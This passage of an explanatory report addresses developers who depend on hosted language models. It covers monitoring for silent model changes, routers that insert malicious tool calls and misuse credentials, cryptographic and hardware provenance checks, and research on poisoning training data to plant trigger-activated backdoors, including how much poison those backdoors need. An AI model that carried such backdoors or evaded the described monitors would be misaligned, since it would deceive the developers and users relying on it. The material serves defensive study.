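Here *n* is the number of different tokens that appeared in either week, and the two *ā* terms are token *i*'s averages for the two weeks. Suppose three tokens averaged −0.32, −1.40 and −4.00 last week and −0.38, −1.25 and −4.09 this week. The gaps are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09, so *S* is 0.10.

The developer then has to use a permutation test to check whether ordinary fluctuation could produce a distance of 0.10. The test uses the same shuffling as Model Equality Testing. If only four of 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 0.10 or more, the *p*-value is 0.004, and the developer can be fairly confident that something changed.

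The researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the test can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by training it for between 1 and 512 extra steps, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using ten replies on each side of every comparison. They scored each method by its AUC, which is the chance that a changed model produces a larger distance than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1.

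| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra exam questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Log probability tracking had higher overall accuracy than the exam questions, but their intervals overlap a lot, so the difference could be chance. At GPT-4.1's prices, though, it is more than 2,000 times cheaper. It can also detect smaller changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, while the smallest deletion detected reliably was one in 16 with the exam questions and half with Model Equality Testing. None of the methods was good at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources and changes the weights much less. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than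 one ordinary training step.

The 14 cents a year pays for one request an hour, so comparing ten replies with ten others takes 20 hours. A developer who wants to detect a change within minutes has to send requests more often. One request a minute would cost sixty times as much, which is still less than $10 a year.

The researchers also monitored 189 commercial endpoints at ten providers, sending each an hourly request for up to several months. They compared each day's replies with the next day's and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of these involved open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

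Part of this imbalance arises because most of the endpoints served open-weight models. Assuming that OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and xAI served only proprietary models, the rate was about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year for open-weight models and 0.3 for proprietary ones, though the proprietary rate is based on only three changes. Still, a developer who chooses an open-weight model for its stability gets that stability only by running the model themselves, because a host can change how it serves published weights at any time.

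The changes remain "suspected" because no provider confirmed one. The researchers asked four providers about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The monitor may have missed many smaller changes because its threshold was deliberately high.

The method's main weakness is its limited availability. Of the 710 endpoints the researchers reached through OpenRouter, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. A provider can also block the method by refusing very short replies. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. A dishonest provider could recognise the letter "x" and return stored log probabilities.

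A large *S* doesn't show what changed either. New chips, a new system prompt and a backdoor could all produce the same distance, and a change that matters to one product may be irrelevant to another. The researchers suggest using the monitor as an alarm that triggers more resource-intensive tests, which seems right because the monitor takes few resources to run but reveals little about the change.

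### Watching near-ties

Chauvin and colleagues later found a way to get similar sensitivity from the text alone. They use what they call border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the reply. If only two tokens are in contention, with scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, the model picks the first with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)/T}}$$

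Suppose the scores are tied and a small update to the weights moves them 0.03 apart. At a temperature of 1, *p* rises from 50% to 50.7%, and a developer would need tens of thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 95%, and a handful of replies is enough. If one token had started with a much higher score, the same update would have made no visible difference at the low temperature, because the model would still have chosen that token every time.

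Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal from almost any small change grows without limit relative to the sampling noise if two or more tokens tie for the highest score, and it disappears if one token leads alone. Computers round the scores, which creates exact ties that should otherwise be very rare. Batching also shifts the scores slightly from one request to the next, which changes the top token, so this test depends on the nondeterminism that makes other tests harder.

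The developer finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the production APIs that Chauvin and colleagues tried. The developer then collects 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later sends each input three more times. The test compares each token's share of the old and new replies using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. If a prompt used to split its replies evenly between two tokens and now always gets one of them, the distance is 0.5.

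When a prompt has two equally likely answers, three replies will all agree a quarter of the time by chance, so one prompt is weak evidence. Using five prompts reduces the problem. In their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues also counted a shift only if it lasted at least four days.

On an extended version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same price. For a single step of fine-tuning, the smallest possible change, the new method reached 0.87.

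Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 inexpensive commercial endpoints every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The host Together AI had publicly announced one of them: on 29 January 2026 it redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. Two more may match another redirection in Together AI's changelog, although they appeared at other hosts. The remaining five have no public explanation. The rate of changes can't be compared with the much lower rate in the earlier study, because the endpoints and thresholds differed.

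About three-quarters of the 131 endpoints in a wider survey had usable border inputs. But the method needs a low temperature and access to the first token the model generates, and providers of the strongest models increasingly fix the temperature at 1 and hide the reasoning that comes before the answer. A developer can still check those models by repeating a set of questions, such as the obscure factual ones that Fang and colleagues use to catch resellers, and comparing the answers. This is slower and less sensitive.

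Neither monitor would have detected Anthropic's hidden safeguard, because it applied only to requests about building frontier models and a test prompt such as "x" would never have triggered it. The same is true of any filter or backdoor that responds to a particular subject. To detect such a change, a developer has to send prompts about that subject, which means suspecting the change in advance.

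### When the model disappears

Security engineers treat availability, meaning that a system works when its users need it, as a security property alongside secrecy and integrity. A developer who uses a hosted model can suddenly lose access to it because of a decision unrelated to the developer.

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on its own staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't verify its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

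Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own platforms the next day, and later on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

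Fable 5 came back with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic had trained and which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become more restrictive for coding and basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A developer who had tested Fable 5 on 10 June therefore lost access to it for nearly three weeks and then had to test it again.

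A business that drafts letters with a language model can survive this kind of interruption by going back to an older model or to human writers, but a machine that loses its connection in the middle of a movement has much less time to switch to a fallback.

### Why providers change models quickly

Providers have good reasons not to freeze a model. A frozen model keeps its bugs, and anyone who has found a way around its safeguards can keep using that method. Anthropic built its new classifier in about two weeks. If customers could have kept the old safeguards until they finished their own tests, so could the people the classifier was meant to stop. Old models also tie up expensive hardware. DeepSeek says that V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much fast memory as the previous generation to store the text it is processing, and the company passed some of the savings on to customers.

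These arguments for speed don't justify secrecy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces an argument for secrecy that Anthropic made in June. Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand probing, while an invisible one can be narrower, raise fewer false alarms, and be ready sooner. Anthropic then called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". A reasonable compromise would be to keep a filter's workings secret but announce when it changes and tell developers whenever it acts on a request. Attackers would learn little that they couldn't discover by trying, and developers would know when to rerun their tests.

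### Pinning, regression tests and a second provider

Version pinning means requesting a fixed version of a model by its full name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", instead of using a name such as "chat-latest", which the provider reassigns to different versions over time. It prevents planned upgrades from reaching a product before the developer has tested them. The log probability monitor provides some evidence that pinning works, since it detected no change in that version of GPT-4o between June and December 2025.

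Pinning usually covers only the weights. The provider can still change its filters and serving software, so a pinned name doesn't protect against bugs like Anthropic's in 2025. Providers also retire pinned versions eventually. A name that contains a version number isn't necessarily pinned, as users of "deepseek-v4-flash" found out, so a developer has to read what the provider promises about the name.

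Regression tests work with any API and show whether a change affects what the developer cares about. The developer keeps a fixed set of realistic requests, each with a rule for judging the answer, and reruns them on a schedule and after every announcement or alarm. For the complaints assistant, one rule might be that a reply never promises a refund.

These tests are poor at detecting rare failures, however. Suppose the assistant wrongly promises a refund in 1% of replies, and an update raises this to 3%. To have an 80% chance of noticing the increase, with a 5% false alarm rate, the developer needs about 770 replies from before the update and 770 from after it. A set of 50 test requests would probably miss the increase. Tests also cover only the situations the developer thought of, and Anthropic's experience suggests that even a model's maker can miss a serious fault despite extensive testing.

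How much a second provider helps with availability depends on which models it offers. A second host for the same model is useful when the first has a technical failure, but it wouldn't have helped in June 2026, because the cloud companies lost Fable 5 too. A developer who had kept an older Claude model ready could have switched to it that evening. A model from another company would also have worked, and would cover the case in which one maker loses all its models at once. But if both companies are American, the same government can restrict both. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

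The substitute needs its own prompts and regression tests, and both go out of date if nobody uses them. Sending it a small share of ordinary requests is a cheap way to catch failures before it is needed. A developer who can't accept any of these risks can run an open-weight model on its own machines, where the weights change only when the developer changes them. That means paying for the hardware and usually settling for a model some months behind the best.

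## Can answers be altered on the way, and can their origin be proved?

An answer can be altered on its way to the developer even when the right model is running unchanged. A router can rewrite an answer without leaving anything the developer could check, and *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports nine routers that did so. A signature from the provider would expose such changes with almost no overhead. Trusted hardware can also show which software and weights produced an answer, but it usually slows the machine by 2% to 20%. Both methods work only if the company running the service adopts them.

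### One request, two encrypted connections

Software usually reaches an API over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption that also protects web pages. TLS stops anyone on the network between two machines from reading or changing the traffic. When a developer uses a router, the router is one of those two machines. It decrypts the request, picks a provider and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection, and the answer comes back the same way. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the router therefore holds the whole exchange in plain text, including prompts, answers and any passwords in them. The router doesn't have to break any encryption, because the developer gave it this access by entering its address.

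Routers often forward requests to other routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives an example from Liu and colleagues' study in which a request passes through a reseller, an aggregator and OpenRouter before reaching the model's host. Each company on the route can read and change the request, and the developer chose only the first.

Alterations do the most harm when the answer contains a tool call, an instruction that the developer's software carries out automatically. Suppose the complaints assistant can issue refunds, and the model outputs a tool call to refund $20 to customer 4417. If a router changes 20 to 200, the instruction is still valid. The developer's software can check that the amount is a number below some limit, but it has no original to compare it with. TLS doesn't detect the change because it only confirms that the message came from the router.

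Testing an answer may not reveal that it was altered in transit. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, altered models' fixes for bugs in Django, a widely used web framework. In 69.0% of cases, the altered fix passed all the public tests but failed a hidden security test, so it would have looked correct to the developer. Statistical tests of the wording are no more reliable here, because a router can change one field and leave the rest in the genuine model's style.

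### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from online marketplaces and shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands, through each router in an isolated environment. They also sent their own credentials through the routers and watched for anyone using those credentials.

One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. Someone used planted Amazon cloud credentials after they had passed through 17 of the free routers. One free router took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet, which held less than $50, according to Crosley.

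These figures cover the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out private services for large firms. It also tested too few paid routers to give much evidence on whether paying helps. One of the 28 was bad, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. None of them misused a credential, but if paid routers were exactly as bad as the free ones, a sample of 28 would still show no misuse about 30% of the time.

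The sample may contain more than nine malicious routers, because others may act maliciously only under conditions that the tests never met. One of the nine did nothing malicious during its first 50 requests, and another altered only certain sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking for approval. A developer who tried either router for an afternoon could easily have concluded that it was safe.

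An honest router can also expose its customers by forwarding their requests to a bad one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, which soon received other people's traffic. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without human approval, so a malicious relay could have run any command on those users' machines.

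Running one's own router avoids relying on an unknown operator but adds software to maintain. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes how attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source router, in March 2026. The code had access to every request and response on affected systems.

### What a developer can do alone

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can install without help. Crosley reports the results, which come from artificial test commands rather than real traffic.

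A policy gate blocks any command that downloads from a site or installs a package, unless that site or package is on the developer's approved list. It stopped all 1,000 malicious commands and wrongly blocked 1.0% of 1,000 harmless ones. But every attack the researchers designed with the gate in mind got through.

Anomaly screening scores each tool call by how suspicious it looks. It flagged 89.0% of plain attacks and about half of the more evasive ones, but also 6.7% of harmless calls. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it caught only 43.5% of the plain attacks.

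The third defence is a log of all requests and responses. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes, so a million entries would need about 1.3 gigabytes. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but after an incident the developer can use it to find which sessions went through the bad router.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from an approved list. The researchers replayed recorded sessions on three programming tasks and inserted one of 400 different malicious tool calls into each. Four popular coding agents blocked none of these calls under any permission setting tested. Some settings include an automatic safety review by a model, but the review requests went through the same router. The study left out Claude Code's default setting, in which a person approves actions one by one, so the result is weak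 evidence about closely supervised agents.

With an approved list added, Claude Code stopped between 31% and 44% of the malicious calls. This is lower than the 100% in the earlier study, probably because the two studies used different attacks. Liu and colleagues tested their gate on downloads and installations, which it is designed to detect. Fu and colleagues also included calls that write faulty code into a file, where there may be no address or package name to check.

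Having a second model review each call, over a direct connection that bypassed the router, stopped 39% to 64% of the attacks. That is better, but 9% to 53% of the actions the reviewing models blocked were harmless. A developer who checked only whether the agents completed their tasks would probably miss the remaining attacks, because success rates fell by just 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

These defences all judge whether a command looks dangerous, and a $200 refund doesn't. To catch it, the developer needs evidence of what the model actually produced.

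### Answers signed by the provider

A digital signature provides evidence that an answer came from the provider and was not altered on the way. The provider computes the signature from the answer with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the answer and signature belong together. If a router changes one character of the answer, the check fails. Email has used signatures this way for years under a standard called DKIM, which lets a receiving server confirm that a message came from the domain it names.

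Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, a draft proposal for an internet standard, sets out what the signature should cover. In simplified form,

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(\text{provider},\ \text{model},\ e,\ H(\text{request}),\ \text{time},\ \text{answer}\big)$$

Here *sk* is the private key and *e* is a random number that the developer's software attaches to its request so that a router cannot pass off an old signed answer as a new one. *H* is a hash function, which turns any file or text into a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. Without the hash of the request, a router could change the question and return a validly signed answer to the changed version. Many routers legitimately alter requests, for example by adding a system prompt, so Flores treats a mismatch as something to report and not as grounds for rejecting the answer.

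A router could also remove the signature. Flores proposes that each provider publish a statement that it signs everything, so that a missing signature counts as a warning.

When a router translates between formats, even harmless changes break a signature over the exact text. Luo and colleagues avoid this by signing only the fields that trigger actions, in a standard form that survives reformatting. A small program on the developer's machine checks the signature before the agent acts. On a widely used open-source router, the system rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones. It added 0.0167% to the response time, or less than 2 milliseconds for a ten-second answer. The signature alone would protect the refund but not the letter to the customer, so a firm whose product is text would also need their optional encryption for the message body.

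APIs often send long answers piece by piece. A signature over the whole answer can't be created until the last piece is ready, so an agent that acts on an earlier piece does so before it can check the signature.

A valid signature proves to anyone with the public key that the provider vouched for this answer. The developer still has to trust the provider to name the right model and to guard its key. Flores states that a provider can sign a false model name. The developer would then have lasting evidence of the false claim, which could matter in court, but couldn't tell from the signature that the claim was false. Signatures also don't stop a router from copying passwords out of a prompt.

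Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. The obstacle is probably motivation, because signing adds little overhead and the customers at risk often buy from someone other than the provider. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* (2026) argues for introducing protections in stages, each of which immediately benefits whoever adopts it.

### Trusted hardware and attestation

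Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't read or alter through ordinary software. The hardware can also issue a signed report of what it has loaded, which is called an attestation. Xie and colleagues describe a version in which the developer's software checks the report before it sends anything:

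1. The operator publishes the source code of its program. Anyone can build the program from the code and compute its hash, *m\**.
2. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the program it has loaded. The result, *m*, is the measurement.
3. The developer's software sends a fresh random number, *n*. The hardware signs a report containing *m*, *n* and a hash of the encryption key that the enclave will use for the connection.
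4. The developer's software checks the signature against the hardware maker's public key. It then checks that *m* = *m\**, that *n* is the number it sent, and that the key in the report is the one at the other end of the connection.

The random number rules out an old report. The key rules out a report that a dishonest machine has borrowed from an honest one.

This can identify a model only if the measured program also hashes the weights when it loads them and adds the hash to the report. Anyone can compute the expected hash of an open-weight model from the published file. The maker of a proprietary model could publish a hash without revealing the weights, and its customers could then confirm that every host ran the same file and that the file had not changed since last month. A quantised copy, which statistical tests often miss, would fail the check because its hash would differ.

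Routers can use attestation without help from the provider. Xie and colleagues built a router in which only 851 lines of code, running in an enclave on Amazon's cloud, handle the text. Billing and account management run outside the enclave. The router's operator can see token counts and the size and timing of messages, but can't read or alter the content. The design blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues had described, and added about 6 milliseconds per request. Because it forwards text unchanged, it can't translate between formats, and translation is one reason people use routers.

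The developer has to trust the hardware maker and trust that somebody has read the published source code properly. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in their own source code and asked two coding agents to find them. One found all ten and the other found eight.

The hardware is a bigger worry. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantee, as most such designs do, but a provider has physical access to its own servers. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with equipment costing less than $1,000, and anyone with such a key can forge reports. Attestation therefore protects well against a careless company, a rogue employee without access to the machines, or an intruder on the network, but less well against a provider willing to tamper with its own hardware to cheat.

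### What the protection costs

Cai and colleagues measured how much trusted hardware slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one NVIDIA H100 chip. It cut throughput (tokens generated per second) by 15.38% with one request at a time and by 2.88% with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy provider works.

Two studies cover newer models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on one H100 in Google's cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used up to eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips and much larger models. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, though they also published high ones.

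| Study | Model size (weights) | Hardware and set-up | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 8 billion | One H100, one request | 15.38% |
| Cai and colleagues | 8 billion | One H100, 64 requests | 2.88% |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 billion | One H100, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 30 billion | One H100, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 billion | One B200, standard software | 34–39% |
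| Asad and Grunseid | 229 billion | Four B200s, tuned software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 229 billion | Eight B200s, tuned software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 397 billion | Eight B200s, adapted software, long to very long prompts | 11.1% falling to 1.9% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower throughput. The table gives losses as a share of normal throughput, as the other two studies do.

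The range is wide because the slowdown comes mostly from communication and hardly at all from the model's arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction the main processor sends to the graphics chip takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. One Qwen model normally took 4.51 milliseconds to generate a token for each of eight requests. Its software sent about 185 instructions in that time, so protection added roughly 2.2 milliseconds, making the step about 50% longer. Bundling the instructions removes most of the delay. In a synthetic test, it cut the extra time from 141% to 4%.

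Larger batches also help because they spread the fixed delay over more tokens. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on NVIDIA's H200, where the overhead was high for short prompts and small batches and fell as both grew. A well-run service could probably offer attestation using a few percent of its capacity. A firm that turns it on without tuning should expect to lose more, and Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity at first.

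Developers can already buy this protection for open-weight models. They can rent a machine like the one Wang and colleagues used and load the model themselves, or pay companies such as Tinfoil and Edgeless Systems for access to models running on attested hardware.

### Mathematical proofs of the computation

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment *c*, a short value that ties it to one set of weights *w* without revealing them. With each answer *y* to a prompt *x*, it sends a proof of the statement

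$$\text{there is a } w \text{ such that } \mathrm{Commit}(w) = c \ \text{ and } \ f(w, x) = y$$

where *f* is the model's computation. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a provider that used other weights would have a negligible chance of producing a valid one. Models that sample at random need an extra step that also fixes the random numbers.

Generating a proof takes a lot of computation, because the provider has to turn billions of multiplications into a form that the proof system can handle. Cai and colleagues describe the overhead for large models as substantial. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, although the finished proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, a provider could prove a few disputed answers but not every reply in a live service.

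The developer must trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof, and must know that the commitment belongs to the model it was billed for. The proof doesn't hide the prompt from the provider.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal activity

*TOPLOC* (2025) offers anyone who has the model's weights a check that requires much less computation. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. The provider records the largest activations from the model's last layer and compresses them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. A checker runs the same prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and compares the activations, allowing for small rounding differences. Checking takes much less time than generating the answer because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them together.

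In the researchers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Only someone who has the model's weights can use it to check answers, which for a proprietary model means the maker or an auditor given access by the maker.

A provider could also get around the fingerprint by having a cheap model write the answer, then running the genuine model once over the finished text to get the right activations. To catch this, the checker would need to examine separately whether the genuine model was likely to have chosen those words. The fingerprint therefore gives weaker assurance than a zero-knowledge proof, but it takes little enough computation to use on ordinary traffic.

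### Are prompts private, and are hidden tokens real?

Developers can't tell from the answers whether a company keeps or reads their prompts. They can plant a credential in a prompt, as Liu and colleagues did, and watch for its use. Any use means it has leaked, but even if nobody uses it, the company may still be storing every prompt.

Trusted hardware is the only mechanism here that helps. The enclave in Xie and colleagues' router writes nothing to disk and keeps nothing between requests, and a developer can confirm this by reading the source code and checking the measurement. But the router then sends the prompt to an ordinary provider, which can do anything with the text. To prove that nobody keeps prompts, the provider would have to run the model in an enclave too, with published software that cannot send the text elsewhere.

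Some providers won't want to prove that nothing is kept, because they store prompts for a time to investigate misuse. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5.1, for example, rules out such a proof. A provider could instead run its safety filters inside the enclave and release only their verdicts, but its staff would then have less information when investigating an attack.

Providers charge for reasoning tokens even when they hide them, so the developer also can't check the token count on the invoice.

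Response time puts a rough upper limit on how many hidden tokens a model could have generated. An invoice for 20,000 hidden tokens on an answer that took ten seconds implies 2,000 tokens a second. Asad and Grunseid measured about 173 tokens a second for a single request to their 229-billion-weight model on eight B200s, so a customer would have reason to question that invoice. This check would not catch a provider that added only 20% to its counts.

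*CoIn* (2025) proposes a stricter audit. The provider hashes every hidden token, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash commits it to the whole list. An auditor then requests a few randomly chosen pieces of the list and checks them against that hash. This stops the provider from inventing a total afterwards. The provider could still have filled the list with junk, so the auditor also tests whether the pieces are relevant to the answer. The method caught up to 94.7% of inflated token counts.

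An enclave could verify the token count more directly, since measured software inside it could count the tokens as the model generates them and sign the total. An attested router can't do this, because it only passes on the number the provider reports. A provider's own signature stops it from later denying that it reported the number, but doesn't prove that the number is correct. Even an accurate count doesn't show whether the model needed that much reasoning, and a provider paid by the token has little reason to shorten it.

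### Genuine weights can still be dangerous

All these mechanisms concern where an answer came from. Flores warns against treating a valid signature as a statement about a model's safety, and Xie and colleagues write that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". If somebody tampered with the complaints model's training data so that it approved any refund when a letter contained a certain phrase, the hash of the weights would still match the published one, because the published file would contain the same fault. The hardware would sign its report, the provider would sign the refund, and the developer's software would correctly accept both.

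## Can a developer's tests find behaviour hidden in a model?

A developer's tests usually won't find hidden behaviour if somebody has tied it to an unusual input and kept that input secret. Tests are good at finding frequent failures on the inputs a product normally receives. If the complaints assistant wrongly promises a refund in one reply out of 50, a tester will see it within a few hundred letters. The tampered version, which approves any refund when a letter contains a secret phrase, can pass a million tests and still approve a refund for the first attacker who uses the phrase.

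### How hidden behaviour gets into a model

The easiest way for an outsider to tamper with a model is to plant text on the web. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from public pages that anyone can write or edit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that public discussion sections on other people's web pages could also carry planted text into training data. It also presents a method for estimating how much of that text survives the model makers' filtering.

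After pretraining, makers fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of example conversations and ratings, which teach it to act as an assistant. Makers often get this data from outside contractors, and a dishonest one could slip in bad examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that after an attacker tampered with 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, the model complied with more than 90% of the harmful requests that contained the attacker's trigger and almost none of the others.

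An insider at the developer can retrain the model directly, without tampering with its training data. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, adds that someone who runs a fine-tuning service or publishes altered models on a public hub can do the same. A host that downloads such a model and rents it out may not know that anything is wrong.

The maker may also want the hidden behaviour. Anthropic's undisclosed safeguard of June 2026, which weakened some answers about building AI models, was a mild case with a protective purpose. A secret loyalty, where a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, would be more worrying. The maker could create the same effect without changing the weights, by adding a few lines of ordinary software on the server.

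### How much poisoned data it takes

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues showed that at least one kind of attack works without the attacker controlling a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which researchers had assumed was necessary. Such a requirement would protect the largest models, because they train on so much text that most attackers could not plant 0.1% of it.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger. They measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, where a rise of 50 means noticeably broken text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack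 failed with 100.

For the largest model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text didn't weaken the attack, probably because larger models need fewer examples to learn something. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean ones or 100,000.

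Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, though, and it is easy to notice once it starts. The researchers also measured it straight after pretraining, before the fine-tuning that every commercial model goes through. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous behaviour, issuing a command chosen by the attacker, would survive. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then fine-tuned them on clean data to work as agents that run commands on a computer. One trigger was a string that never occurs in normal text, and the other was ordinary-looking text that could turn up in a user's own request. The table gives the share of prompts containing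 the trigger on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary-looking trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also did as well as unpoisoned models on general benchmarks, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest model size, so comparing benchmark scores would have given a developer no reason to suspect poisoning.

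At 0.1%, the text planted in this attack came to about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run, and another run with 20 times as much poison scored 0.8%, so both figures are mostly noise. 250 documents is not a safe estimate of the poison needed for every backdoor. Harmful actions that survive fine-tuning seem to need much more, though nobody has measured how much more at the size of a frontier model. The attack's success rose with model size in every configuration that Hu and colleagues tried, which is a bad sign, but the makers of large models also do far more training after pretraining.

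Whether clean training removes a backdoor probably depends on what the clean data covers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a round of clean preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and rewards the better one, switched the backdoor off. That backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, which the preference data trains a model not to do. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public collection, but their backdoor barely changed, from 92.0% to 91.3%. It made an agent run a command, which had little to do with the safety conversations in the data.

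### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer sends the complaints assistant *n* letters, picked at random from the kind it will receive, and every reply is acceptable. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* good replies in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest rate that survives is

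$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The failure rate is probably below 1% after 300 clean tests and below 0.1% after 3,000. These limits are useful but not very strong. A firm that answers 100,000 letters a year could pass 300 tests and still send nearly 1,000 bad replies.

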